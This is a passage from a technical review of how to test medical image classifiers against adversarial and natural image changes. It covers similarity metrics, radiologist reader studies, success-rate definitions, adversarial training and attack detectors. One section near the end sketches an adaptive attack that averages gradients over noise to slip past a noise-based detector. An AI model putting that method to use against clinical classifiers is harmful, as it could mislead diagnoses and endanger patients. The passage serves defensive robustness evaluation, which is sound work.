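Paul and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the height of the letters after the software resized the photograph, rising sharply between about 6 and 10 pixels. On a film 43 cm high, a letter 1 cm tall is about 5 pixels high in a 224-pixel image and 12 pixels high in a 512-pixel one. If X-ray models behave similarly, a model that seems unaffected by written text at the smaller size may be unaffected only because the letters are too small for it to recognize. Testers should report the height of the letters in the image the model receives.

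Vision-language models also need a sensitivity test, because they can answer from the question alone. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) found that accompanying text dominated the models' answers about chest X-rays even when the X-ray contained the evidence. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) replaced the whole X-ray, not just a lesion, with one that had the opposite label. Four systems did not change about half of the answers that had been correct for the original X-ray, and another model answered "yes" to every question regardless of the X-ray.

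## Measuring failure and checking that the diagnosis is unchanged

After any of these tests, someone who can read the films has to check whether the altered ones still show the same diagnosis. These readers' time is expensive, so many researchers rely on automatic scores. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers on generated medical images and found that the most common kind of check was a score comparing an image with an original.

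### What the similarity scores measure

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time, commonly 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results over the whole film. For one window, with m for mean brightness, s for the standard deviation and c for the covariance between the two versions:

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂))

The symbols with a dash refer to the altered image. The constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1.

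SSIM can rate erasing a nodule as a smaller change than a harmless rise in brightness. The faint nodule of 80 pixels, each 0.03 brighter than the lung around it, touches fewer than 400 of the roughly 50,000 SSIM windows on a 224 by 224 film. Erasing it lowers SSIM in those windows to about 0.8 at worst, so the whole film still scores above 0.998. A harmless 10% rise in brightness scores lower, between 0.991 and 0.996 in all but the darkest parts.

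Reviews of image quality report the same weakness. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) warns that SSIM may respond too little to medically important local changes, yet it responds to a slight shift that barely affects quality. *M3-Score* (2026) cites studies of several scan types in which SSIM and PSNR (a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel difference) missed local structural errors.

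Researchers disagree about how well SSIM matches human judgments of image quality. *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024) concludes that SSIM and PSNR usually don't agree with human readers. *Deep Generative Models for 3D Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) cites a comparison on radiology images in which one SSIM variant agreed strongly with human readers. Even that variant would not show that the diagnosis is unchanged, because a film can still deserve a high quality rating after its only nodule has disappeared.

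LPIPS compares the responses that the two images produce inside a neural network trained on photographs:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ wₗ · ‖Φₗ(x) − Φₗ(x′)‖²

Φₗ is the response of layer l. The weights wₗ come from judgements of which photographs look alike, made by people who were not looking for nodules. Again, averaging over the image gives a small region little influence on the result.

FID uses a similar network but compares two collections of images instead of two images:

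FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the network's responses over a collection, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is undefined for a single film. If someone gave every patient another patient's film, the collection would stay the same and the FID would be exactly 0.

The number of films also affects FID. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, repeatedly split 320 real films from one hospital into random halves, and the FID between the halves still averaged 43.4. Their most realistic generated set scored 53.4 on all 320 films but between 85 and 100 on the 80 films for each disease, probably because smaller sets inflate the score. The FID of 51.23 that Pal and colleagues report for their text-guided attack is hard to interpret without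 the number of films and a similar baseline between sets of real films.

BRISQUE predicts the quality rating a person would give an image from statistics on how each pixel's brightness relates to that of its neighbours. The original version was trained on photographs rated by people, and *Charting the Path Forward* (2024), a review of CT image quality, cites a version modified for MRI. Because BRISQUE doesn't compare the image with the clean film, a nodule could be neatly erased without changing the score.

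### A direct test on brain tumours

Deo and colleagues blurred the edges of tumours in real brain MRI scans or changed the brightness pattern inside them, each at three strengths. FID, LPIPS and nearly all the other scores they recorded barely changed. But an estimate of how well software could outline the tumour fell from 0.948 to 0.845 under the strongest blur and to 0.881 under the strongest brightness change.

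The same scores changed sharply under noise, but not in proportion to the harm. FID worsened markedly under two kinds of noise, but in tests on blood-vessel scans, the strongest level of one lowered the outlining score from 0.907 to 0.799, while the strongest level of the other lowered it to 0.451.

One weakness of the experiment is that a second network estimated the quality of the tumour outlines, even though expert outlines existed, so the size of the drops is uncertain. Another is that Deo and colleagues treat LPIPS mainly as a score for sets of images, whereas attack studies usually compare each altered film with its original, which might be more sensitive.

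Similarity scores are still useful for describing how visibly an attack changes the image and for discarding badly damaged films before a radiologist reviews them. Scoring only the region around the lesion would make the scores more sensitive to changes there, but they still wouldn't show whether a radiologist would report the lesion. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025) adds a comparison based on a network trained on medical images, but presents it as no substitute for clinical ground truth.

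Reporting many image-similarity scores adds less information than it seems to. Curl and colleagues found that SSIM, PSNR and the ℓ2 length of the change were closely correlated in their experiments. The rank correlation between PSNR and ℓ2 length had to be exactly −1, because for images of a fixed size PSNR is the ℓ2 length on a reversed logarithmic scale.

### Two questions for a radiologist

A reader study has to ask separately whether an image looks altered and what disease it shows, because one answer doesn't determine the other. A smartphone photograph of an X-ray with glare across one corner looks altered but can show the same diagnosis as the original. Expertly erasing a nodule from a CT scan can change the diagnosis it shows without leaving visible signs of editing.

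Whether an edit changes the correct diagnosis decides whether a classifier's changed answer is an error. Readers' ability to spot the edit matters for fraud and file security, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is unchanged. A tester can therefore draw only limited conclusions from the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, whose readers looked for edits but gave no diagnoses.

Two recent studies show how hard the first question is. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) summarises one of them. Seventeen radiologists from six countries viewed 264 X-rays, half of them generated. At first they didn't know the study's purpose and only ranked the technical quality of images, some of which were made with ChatGPT. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images without having been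 told there were any. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from synthetic with 75% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images and from 62% to 78% on chest X-rays from RoentGen, a generator built for them. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

The same radiologists did much better on the second question. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary from an urgent-care journal, reports a diagnostic accuracy of about 92% on both generated and real images. So a generated X-ray can clearly show the intended finding whether or not a reader realises it is synthetic.

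Wang and colleagues used newer image generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to make chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or pneumonia. In one method, the generator received only a text description based on a real report. In the other, it also received a normal X-ray to edit, from a patient of similar age and the same sex. Four radiologists judged 1,280 generated X-rays and 320 real ones, one at a time.

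| Films | Share the radiologists called synthetic |
|---|---|
| Real films with disease | 7.6% |
| Text only, gpt-image-2 | 48.7% |
| Text only, Gemini | 63.5% |
| Edited normal film, gpt-image-2 | 30.2% |
| Edited normal film, Gemini | 37.8% |

The radiologists missed more than half of the generated films and about two-thirds of those edited from a normal film. The edited films are the closer comparison because attack studies usually alter a real film too. An attack that makes only slight changes could be even harder to notice, although neither study tested one.

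When each radiologist compared an edited film they had missed with a real film showing the same disease, they identified the synthetic one 79.1% of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84.4% for Gemini. In a clinic, radiologists would usually have only the patient's earlier films for comparison, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether those help.

The proportion of synthetic films also affects how often radiologists are right when they call a film synthetic. In this study, four-fifths of the films were synthetic, and 96% of those that the radiologists called synthetic really were. If only 1% of films were synthetic and the radiologists behaved in the same way, about 6% of the films they called synthetic would be.

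### Designing the diagnostic reader study

To check whether an attack preserved the diagnosis, the tester can mix altered films, clean films and any regeneration controls in random order and have radiologists read them without knowing which is which. The radiologists also shouldn't know the classifier's answers or the proportion of altered films. Wang and colleagues did much of this, but they told the people reading the films which disease each one was meant to show. That was acceptable because they were studying whether the films looked real, but it would give away the answer in a diagnostic study.

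Each radiologist should record every relevant finding as present, absent or uncertain before anyone asks whether the film looks altered, because that question may lead them to hunt for edits and read the film differently. They should see the clean and altered versions of a film weeks apart, since a reader who remembers the first version may repeat the earlier answer.

Both versions also need the same size and file format. If the attack altered a 224 by 224 image and the radiologist compares the result with the full-size original, a thin pleural line may have disappeared only because the image was shrunk.

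The reading list should also repeat some of the clean films to measure ordinary disagreement. Suppose readers change their diagnosis on 8% of clean repeats and 26% of altered films. The alteration would then account for about 18 percentage points of the disagreement. If they instead changed their diagnosis on 25% of clean repeats, the study would give almost no evidence that the attack had changed the visible disease.

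One reader isn't enough, because individual readers differ so much. The formula for κ corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each call 90% of films unchanged, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of only 0.44. In Wang and colleagues' study, κ among the four radiologists was 0.31 for text-only films and 0.13 for edited ones, so which films counted as detected depended heavily on the reader.

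With several readers, the tester has to decide beforehand how to combine their answers. If three readers each have an independent 90% chance of finding the diagnosis unchanged on a given film, at least two will find it unchanged 97% of the time, but all three will only 73% of the time. A study could report either figure as the share of films with the diagnosis preserved.

Checking more films gives a more precise estimate of how often the diagnosis is unchanged. If readers find it unchanged on 31 of 42 films (73.8%), the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 85%. For the same share of 400 films, the interval is about 69% to 78%.

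Readings of the same film are not independent, so they should not be counted as separate films. The 5,120 readings of generated films in Wang and colleagues' study came from four people and 320 source cases, so their main statistical model allowed for differences between readers and between cases. A simpler approach is to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole films, with all their readings. This treats the readers as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with different radiologists.

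### One attack, several success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of films counted, but studies differ in what they count as a success and which films they include. In an invented example, a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 clean films correctly. An attack changes 400 of those correct labels to wrong ones, and the 150 films that were already misclassified stay wrong.

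| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the attack flipped | 400 / 850 | 47.1% |
| Flips where readers found the diagnosis unchanged | 295 / 850 | 34.7% |
| Flips that regeneration alone does not cause | 280 / 850 | 32.9% |
| All wrong answers after the attack | 550 / 1,000 | 55.0% |

The second row shows the result if readers find the diagnosis unchanged on 73.8% of the 400 flipped films, the share Pal and colleagues report for their many-disease films. The third shows the result if passing films through the generator without an attack flips 120 of the same 400, so that the search accounts for the other 280.

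The last row includes the 150 original errors, which the attack did not cause. Pal and colleagues compare the answer after the attack with the film's label, so by their definition a film that the classifier already misread can count as a success. Curl and colleagues' success rates have the same problem.

The second and third rows correct for different problems, and a careful tester would want to correct for both. Readers rejected 105 flips and regeneration caused 120, but these totals don't show how many flips are in both groups. If all 105 are among the 120, 280 flips remain and the rate is 32.9%. If none are, 175 remain and the rate is 20.6%. To find the actual rate, the tester has to record both results for each film.

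Even the corrected rate may underestimate the classifier's weakness. The search probably stopped at the first image that flipped the answer, so for some of the 105 rejected films, a longer search might have found another image that did so without changing the diagnosis.

### AUROC under attack

AUROC under attack depends on which films the attacker may change. In the earlier example of seven chest films, the three with a collapsed lung score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the four healthy ones score 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the clean AUROC is 0.92. If an attack lowers the score of every diseased film by 0.15 and raises the score of every healthy film by 0.15, the AUROC falls to 0.58. If it can change only the diseased films, the AUROC falls to 0.83. A study should therefore report whether the attack changed diseased films, healthy films or both.

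In the first case, the attack flips two of the six answers that were correct at a threshold of 0.5, a success rate of 33%. The same attack on the same films gives an AUROC of 0.58, so one study's AUROC can't be compared with another's success rate.

### Several findings and unequal harm

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion and a pneumothorax, and an attack makes the classifier miss only the pneumothorax. The attack succeeds if any changed finding counts. It fails under Pal and colleagues' rule, which requires the classifier to miss every disease on the original label. Counting each finding separately gives one success and one failure.

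Ghamizi and colleagues argue that ordinary success rates mislead for films like this one. Their top-1 and top-3 figures use k-accuracy, which compares the k highest-ranked findings in the label with the k that the classifier ranks highest:

k-accuracy = (number of findings on both lists) / k

A model's score is the average over all films. If a film's label lists effusion and pneumothorax and the classifier ranks effusion and pneumonia highest, the 2-accuracy is 0.5. With 18 findings, a random ranking would average 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, so results for different k need different baselines.

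Partial credit suits films with several diseases, but the definition has a problem with yes-or-no labels. If only effusion is present, the other 17 findings tie for second and third place on the label's list, so the software has to choose two of them arbitrarily to calculate 3-accuracy. The classifier can then earn credit for ranking a disease in its top three that the patient doesn't have. With k = 1 and two diseases present, the classifier can lose all credit for correctly ranking one of them first. A clearer measure would be the share of the findings present that the classifier ranks in its top three.

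Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Ghamizi and colleagues consider it worse to confuse diseases with different treatments than diseases with similar ones, and worse to confuse diseases that rarely occur together. Their RISK metric uses only the last of these ideas. From the NIH films, they calculated how rarely each pair of findings occurs together and scaled the results into weights C. For an attacked film x* and the finding y* that the model ranked highest before the attack:

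RISK = Σⱼ M(x*)ⱼ · C(y*)ⱼ

M(x*)ⱼ is the model's output for finding j after the attack. Infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung, often occurs with atelectasis in the NIH films but rarely with pneumothorax. Suppose the clean prediction is infiltration, with made-up weights of 0.1 for atelectasis and 0.7 for pneumothorax. If an attack moves the scores to 0.8 for atelectasis and 0.1 for pneumothorax, the RISK is 0.15. Swapping those two scores raises it to 0.57.

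Ghamizi and colleagues tested six models against three versions of their attack and found RISK values from 0.17 to 0.28. They report that none of the ordinary error measures correlated with RISK, so it adds information. But it measures how unusual a wrong answer is, not how harmful. If an attack pushes every score to zero, RISK is also zero, even if the classifier has missed a pneumothorax that needs urgent treatment. The metric also starts from the model's prediction on the clean image, which may have been wrong.

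A hospital could instead ask clinicians to weight each kind of error by how serious it is. Suppose they give a missed pneumothorax a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1. An attack that causes 50 of each scores 550, and one that causes 100 false alarms scores 100, although both flipped 100 answers. People will disagree about the weights, so the tester should set them before running the attack and publish the number of misses and false alarms for each finding. Readers can then apply their own weights.

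### Comparing attacks fairly

Tian and colleagues' bias field attack made ResNet50 misclassify images less often than their noise attacks did, but this doesn't show that uneven brightness is less dangerous. The attacks searched different sets of altered images, and there is no common scale for comparing a smooth field that brightens one corner by 20% with noise that changes each pixel by 0.1.

The success rates of two perturbation sets have a guaranteed order only when one set contains the other, as tilts of up to 10 degrees contain tilts of up to 5 degrees. Neither tilt nor noise contains the other, so their ranking can reverse when the tester widens one of the ranges.

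One way to compare attacks is to match them on validity, meaning how often radiologists find the diagnosis unchanged. Suppose attack A flips 60% of the classifier's correct answers and readers find the diagnosis unchanged on 95% of those films, while attack B flips 80% but readers find it unchanged on only half. The rates of valid failure are then 57% for A and 40% for B, but B may have scored lower because it was too strong. The tester should reduce B's strength on a separate set of films until its validity also reaches 95%, then run both attacks on the test films and check their validity again.

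A fair comparison also requires giving both attacks the same access to the model. A white-box attack will usually beat one that uses only the classifier's outputs, even if the second searches a more dangerous set of images. Search effort is harder to match, because one step through a diffusion model takes far more computing than one step of PGD. The tester can give both attacks the same number of classifier queries, report computing time, and show how success grows with effort. If one attack's success rate is still rising when the other's has levelled off, the attacks need a longer search before they can be compared.

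The two attacks should use the same clean films, classifier and threshold. The tester can then compare results film by film, which is more precise than comparing two separate percentages. Suppose that on 850 films, attack A alone succeeds on 100 and attack B alone on 60. A's success rate is 4.7 percentage points higher than B's, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 7.6.

Matching attacks in this way shows which kind of change the classifier is least robust to. To decide which change is the bigger problem in a hospital, someone also has to estimate how often each occurs there.

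### A checklist for published results

- Find the permitted changes, in units that another group could reproduce, and the reason for the chosen range.
- Look for the classifier's performance on the same films before the attack.
- Work out the denominator of the success rate, and whether original errors count as successes.
- Check who judged the diagnosis, how many readers and films there were, and how often readers changed their minds about clean repeats. A high SSIM doesn't replace this.
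- If a generator made the images, look for a regeneration control that had as many tries as the attack.
- For several diseases, look for separate counts of misses and false alarms for each finding.
- Note the attacker's access to the model, and whether a longer search would still have found more failures.
- Distrust a ranking of attacks unless they used the same films and classifier and readers accepted a similar share of the altered images.

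## Training and screening against these failures

A developer whose classifier fails one of these tests can retrain it on altered images, correct images before classification, or try to detect altered images and send them to a person. Retraining has the most supporting evidence, but most of that evidence concerns small pixel changes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the attacker's search as part of training. With w for the classifier's weights, the developer's problem is:

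minimise over w the average of [ max over θ in Θ of L(f_w(T(x, θ)), y) ]

The loss is averaged over the training images. For each batch, the software keeps the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It then keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. It has to search again for the next batch because the old altered images may no longer be the worst ones for the new weights.

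*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) defines the problem for a general set of image changes, so the method isn't limited to pixel budgets. It also warns that adversarial training requires extra computation and can lower accuracy.

Training keeps the label y the same for every change in Θ, so if some of those changes erase a nodule, the classifier learns to report nodules that are no longer visible. Edits that change the diagnosis need the new label y′, as in a sensitivity test. Calivá and colleagues similarly trained an MRI network to reproduce small added features.

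Training against one set of changes can leave a model weak against another, as two invented linear classifiers show. Model A computes its logit from 1,000 pixels, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01. Model B uses 100 pixels, all with a weight of 0.03. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move A's logit by 0.31 and B's by 0.09, so training against that attack would favour B. But brightening every pixel by 0.06 raises B's logit by 0.18 and leaves A's unchanged, because A's weights cancel out.

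In general computer vision, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training networks against elastic deformations, which are smooth warps, sometimes made them less robust to other image changes. The results also depended on the size of the changes, so testing at a single size can be misleading.

### Does pixel robustness help with other changes in radiology?

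Adversarial training clearly helps against the kind of attack used in training. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), a medical classifier trained at ε = 0.005 lost little accuracy under norm-bounded attacks that caused a large drop in accuracy for the ordinarily trained version. There is little direct evidence that this protection extends to other image changes, and most of it comes from two small studies that used simulated changes.

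Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five medical image collections, with and without adversarial training at a pixel budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks got almost everything wrong, while the adversarially trained ones kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points.

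They then tested both kinds of network on the corrupted images of MedMNIST-C. Adversarial training helped on every collection except the chest X-rays, four of the five in total. It raised balanced accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9% on retinal scans and from 24.9% to 45.8% on bowel-tissue slides.

Another experiment by Mouton and colleagues suggests why. They slightly altered each training image so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged but mislabelled. A second network trained only on these images still scored 81.6% on ordinary chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. The tiny patterns that attacks exploit must therefore carry real information about the diagnosis, and a network that learns to ignore them loses that information. The second network also did well on the corrupted chest X-rays, so ignoring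 the patterns may have helped less on chest X-rays.

All the images were 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, one pixel of an adult chest film covers more than a centimetre, so the result may not hold for findings such as a thin pleural line.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested contrast changes on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer. Adversarial training alone left the X-ray and ultrasound models sensitive to contrast. It also gave the mammogram model little protection against pixel attacks, usually no more than 5 percentage points over ordinary training.

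The mammogram result may reflect a very small training budget. The study used ε = 0.15 for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and described ℓ2 as the common choice of norm. If it used ℓ2 on a 0 to 1 scale, a change spread evenly over the image would move each pixel by about 0.04 of a grey level. A larger budget might have protected the model better, but Dong and colleagues observed that smaller budgets tend to preserve more accuracy on unaltered images.

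Neither study tested tilt, generated images or edits to devices, so a developer shouldn't assume that pixel training protects against any of them.

### Defences against the text-guided attack

Pal and colleagues tested three defences against their attack, which changes a chest X-ray through an image generator's prompt. The table gives AUROC on the multi-disease task. The undefended figures are for their EfficientNet, which scored 0.7989 on clean X-rays.

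| Defence | Text-guided | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4441 | 0.5232 | 0.4959 | 0.5080 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.4578 | 0.5360 | 0.5118 | 0.5120 |
| JPEG compression | 0.4646 | 0.5246 | 0.5329 | 0.5247 |
| Adversarial training, 50% adversarial samples | 0.4937 | 0.5681 | 0.5769 | 0.5749 |
| Adversarial training, 75% adversarial samples | 0.5362 | 0.5813 | 0.5985 | 0.5991 |

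Smoothing recovered 4% of the AUROC lost to the text-guided attack, and JPEG compression recovered 6%. Both remove fine detail, which can weaken pixel noise but does little to a change the generator has blended into the film. Adversarial training at 75% recovered about 26%, which left the AUROC at 0.5362, still close to chance.

Pal and colleagues don't report the retrained classifier's AUROC on clean films, so it's unclear whether the defence reduced performance on them. They also don't say whether they ran the attack again on the retrained classifier. If they reused the images from the original attack, a new search could well find more failures and lower the AUROC further.

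Some of the training labels may also have been wrong, because every attacked film kept its original label in the retraining. The clinician in the same study read 26.2% of the many-disease films differently after the attack. If the training films changed as often, about a fifth of the images in the 75% mix had the wrong label. The developer could have a radiologist check a sample of the attacked films before training. Retraining on films regenerated with an ordinary prompt would also show how much of the gain comes from the classifier adapting to the generator's images.

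### A better result on CT phantoms

Balli and colleagues had much more success with the network that rates CT images of a plastic phantom. They generated new attacks throughout training and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. The success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the network's ratings fell from 52% to 7%. When they also trained the network to resist attacks on its location marks, the rate was 13%. The network's performance on clean images did not change significantly.

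How much retraining improves robustness seems to depend on how the attacks are generated. In preliminary experiments, Balli and colleagues retrained the network on attacks prepared in advance and saw no gain in robustness. Pal and colleagues describe adding previously generated images to the training set, which may partly explain their weaker result.

The 7% figure probably overstates the network's safety. A single-step attack still changed about 60% of the ratings at a budget of 0.1, or 25/255, although it had almost no effect below 0.01. The Carlini–Wagner search already seemed weak before the retraining, so a multi-step PGD search on the retrained network would be a better test.

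The two studies can't show that generated changes are harder to defend against than pixel changes, because they used different images (patients' X-rays in one, a phantom in the other), networks, training methods and measures of failure. To test this, someone would need to train one classifier against both attacks, generating new images for each attack throughout training.

### Training for ordinary variation

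Changes in exposure and contrast are easier to train for, because a developer can add random variation without searching for the worst case. In the study by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the X-ray models trained on contrast changes performed best on test images with altered contrast, as expected. On mammograms, most methods that used contrast changes gave worse Brier scores on clean images.

Their own method combines contrast changes with adversarial training and penalises the model when its predictions for the clean, contrast-changed and attacked versions of an image disagree. On X-rays, it did not reduce clean accuracy and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of plain adversarial training under strong attacks. On ultrasound, it lost some clean accuracy.

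*Noise Injection* (2025) added random noise while training COVID-19 classifiers on chest X-rays. This helped less on films from new sources as the training sources became less alike, perhaps because varied sources already provide much of the variation that noise adds.

Correcting the image can work better than retraining when the cause is known. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tested a breast density classifier on images from one mammography scanner model. AUROC was 0.52 when the software rescaled the full range of pixel values, 0.80 when it used the scanner's display window and 0.89 after an exposure correction. Smoothing helped far less against the text-guided attack, whose changes have no single known cause to correct.

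CT scans vary partly because of the reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the slices look softer or sharper. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) found that changing from a soft to a sharp kernel shifted a nodule detector's internal responses in almost the same direction for four manufacturers. Training on one manufacturer's kernels might therefore help with another's, but this would need to be tested separately.

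Passing a test of simple distortions doesn't show that a retrained classifier is ready for a new scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* found that, on mammograms, these distortions predicted very little loss of performance where real scanner changes caused substantial drops. Generated scanner changes correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 96% of model and scanner combinations, but underestimated by how much.

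### Training on generated films

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 chest X-rays from text describing the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They compared training on a mix of these and about 66,000 real X-rays from MIMIC with training on the generated X-rays first and the real ones afterwards. The table gives AUROC.

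| Test films | Real films only | Mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |

Training first on generated films gave the best result on all four collections, without reducing performance on films from the original source. Mixing real and generated films did not improve results on a fifth collection, VinDr, and its benefits elsewhere levelled off at about 300,000 generated films.

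Moroianu and colleagues give good evidence that generated films can help a classifier work in other hospitals, but they did not test attacks. Their automatic filter checked the patient's apparent age, sex and race in each generated film, but not whether the film showed the requested disease. An existing classifier detected the requested findings with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the generated films, compared with 0.88 on real films, so some of the disease labels may have been wrong.

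*Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) warns that large numbers of generated films may look more varied without covering more combinations of findings. For example, a developer worried that a classifier relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would need to request films that show a drain without a pneumothorax.

### Training on edited films to break shortcuts

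In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one finding at a time to real chest X-rays. When they edited normal films this way, existing classifiers also gave higher scores for findings other than the one requested. Cooke and colleagues take this as evidence of a shortcut in which any sign of illness raises every score.

Part of that rise may have been correct, because films edited to show another finding often showed an enlarged heart too. Two readers assessed 800 edited films. For most of the other requested findings, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the films, and for fluid in the lungs they saw one in 92%.

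Training on edited and real films together raised AUROC by 3% to 19% on the NIH and MIMIC films, and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of the six findings. The retrained classifier relied much less on the original shortcut but developed a slight one in the opposite direction. Each edit added only one finding, so the classifier learned to give lower scores to other findings when one was present. This could harm a patient with both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same film.

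*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) points out that an edit can make the requested change and still alter another finding or move a support device. If that happens and the film keeps its other labels, the training set contains errors. Before training on edited films, a developer should have readers check every labelled finding, not just the one the edit was meant to change.

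### Detecting altered images

Some developers leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach with adversarial training on cancer classifiers. The table gives accuracy on an even mix of clean and attacked images at ε = 0.004.

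| Defence | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The comparison favours the detector because the calculation excludes any attacked images it can discard, while the adversarially trained classifier has to diagnose them. In a hospital, someone would still have to read every rejected scan.

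The best detector identified the attacked images with 100% accuracy for CT and mammography and 90% for MRI, but became less reliable as the changes got smaller. Joel and colleagues argue that very small changes are also less likely to alter the diagnosis. They tested only norm-bounded attacks and had trained their detectors on very similar ones.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a detector that needs no training. It adds weak random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's score changes. Noise barely changes the score of most clean images, but it can disrupt a carefully tuned attack and push the score back towards the original diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median change and flags the image if that change is more than twice the standard deviation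 seen on clean images.

Across three classifiers and collections of chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the prediction. The method caught 86.1% of attacked images in a separate analysis that included failed attacks on one chest X-ray classifier. Missing a failed attack does less harm, since the classifier's prediction hasn't changed.

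False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice. If 10 of every 10,000 films were attacked, the detector would flag nine or ten of them along with about 300 clean films.

### Can an attacker get around the noise test?

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", meaning one designed by someone who knows about the detector. They argue that an attack that resists noise is difficult to make, but they didn't try to make one. Researchers expect defences to be tested against adaptive attacks because many, including defensive distillation, have failed against them.

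Their attacks were also unusually easy to undo, because each search stopped as soon as the prediction changed. Suppose an attack lowers a pneumonia score from 0.90 to 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5. If noise then raises it to 0.80, the jump of 0.35 gives the attack away. An attacker who knew about the noise could keep searching until the score stayed low with noise added:

maximise the average over η of L(f(x + δ + η), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

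Here η is the same kind of random noise that the detector adds. At each step, the attacker makes perhaps 20 noisy copies of the image, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average. If the final score is 0.03 without noise and 0.06 with it, the score changes by only 0.03 and the detector may pass the image. A search of 100 steps would need 2,000 gradient calculations, which is practical for an attacker with access to the model.

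This attack might fail at a very small budget, but someone has to run it to find out. Until then, the 94.8% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

The noise test also seems poorly suited to changes other than small pixel patterns. Weak noise won't straighten a tilted film or remove a bias field, so the classifier may give the same wrong answer with and without noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that the method would work less well on patches, but argue that people would easily see a patch on a radiograph.

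### Signing images at the scanner

Software can use a digital signature to detect tampering without analyzing what the image shows. The scanner computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Before classification, the hospital's software computes the hash again and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. An unsigned hash offers less protection, because someone who can replace the image may also be able to replace the hash.

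Even resizing an image or saving it as a JPEG breaks the signature, so every system that legitimately changes the file has to check the old signature and add its own. The signature should also cover the patient's details, or someone could attach a genuine image to the wrong patient.

Signing images does not protect against natural variation, such as a bad exposure, and the technical data stored with an image may not reveal the problem either. The 2026 study of CT kernels describes the failures it found in lung-nodule software as "invisible to DICOM metadata". A hospital therefore needs to check image quality as well as signatures.

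### What regulators ask for

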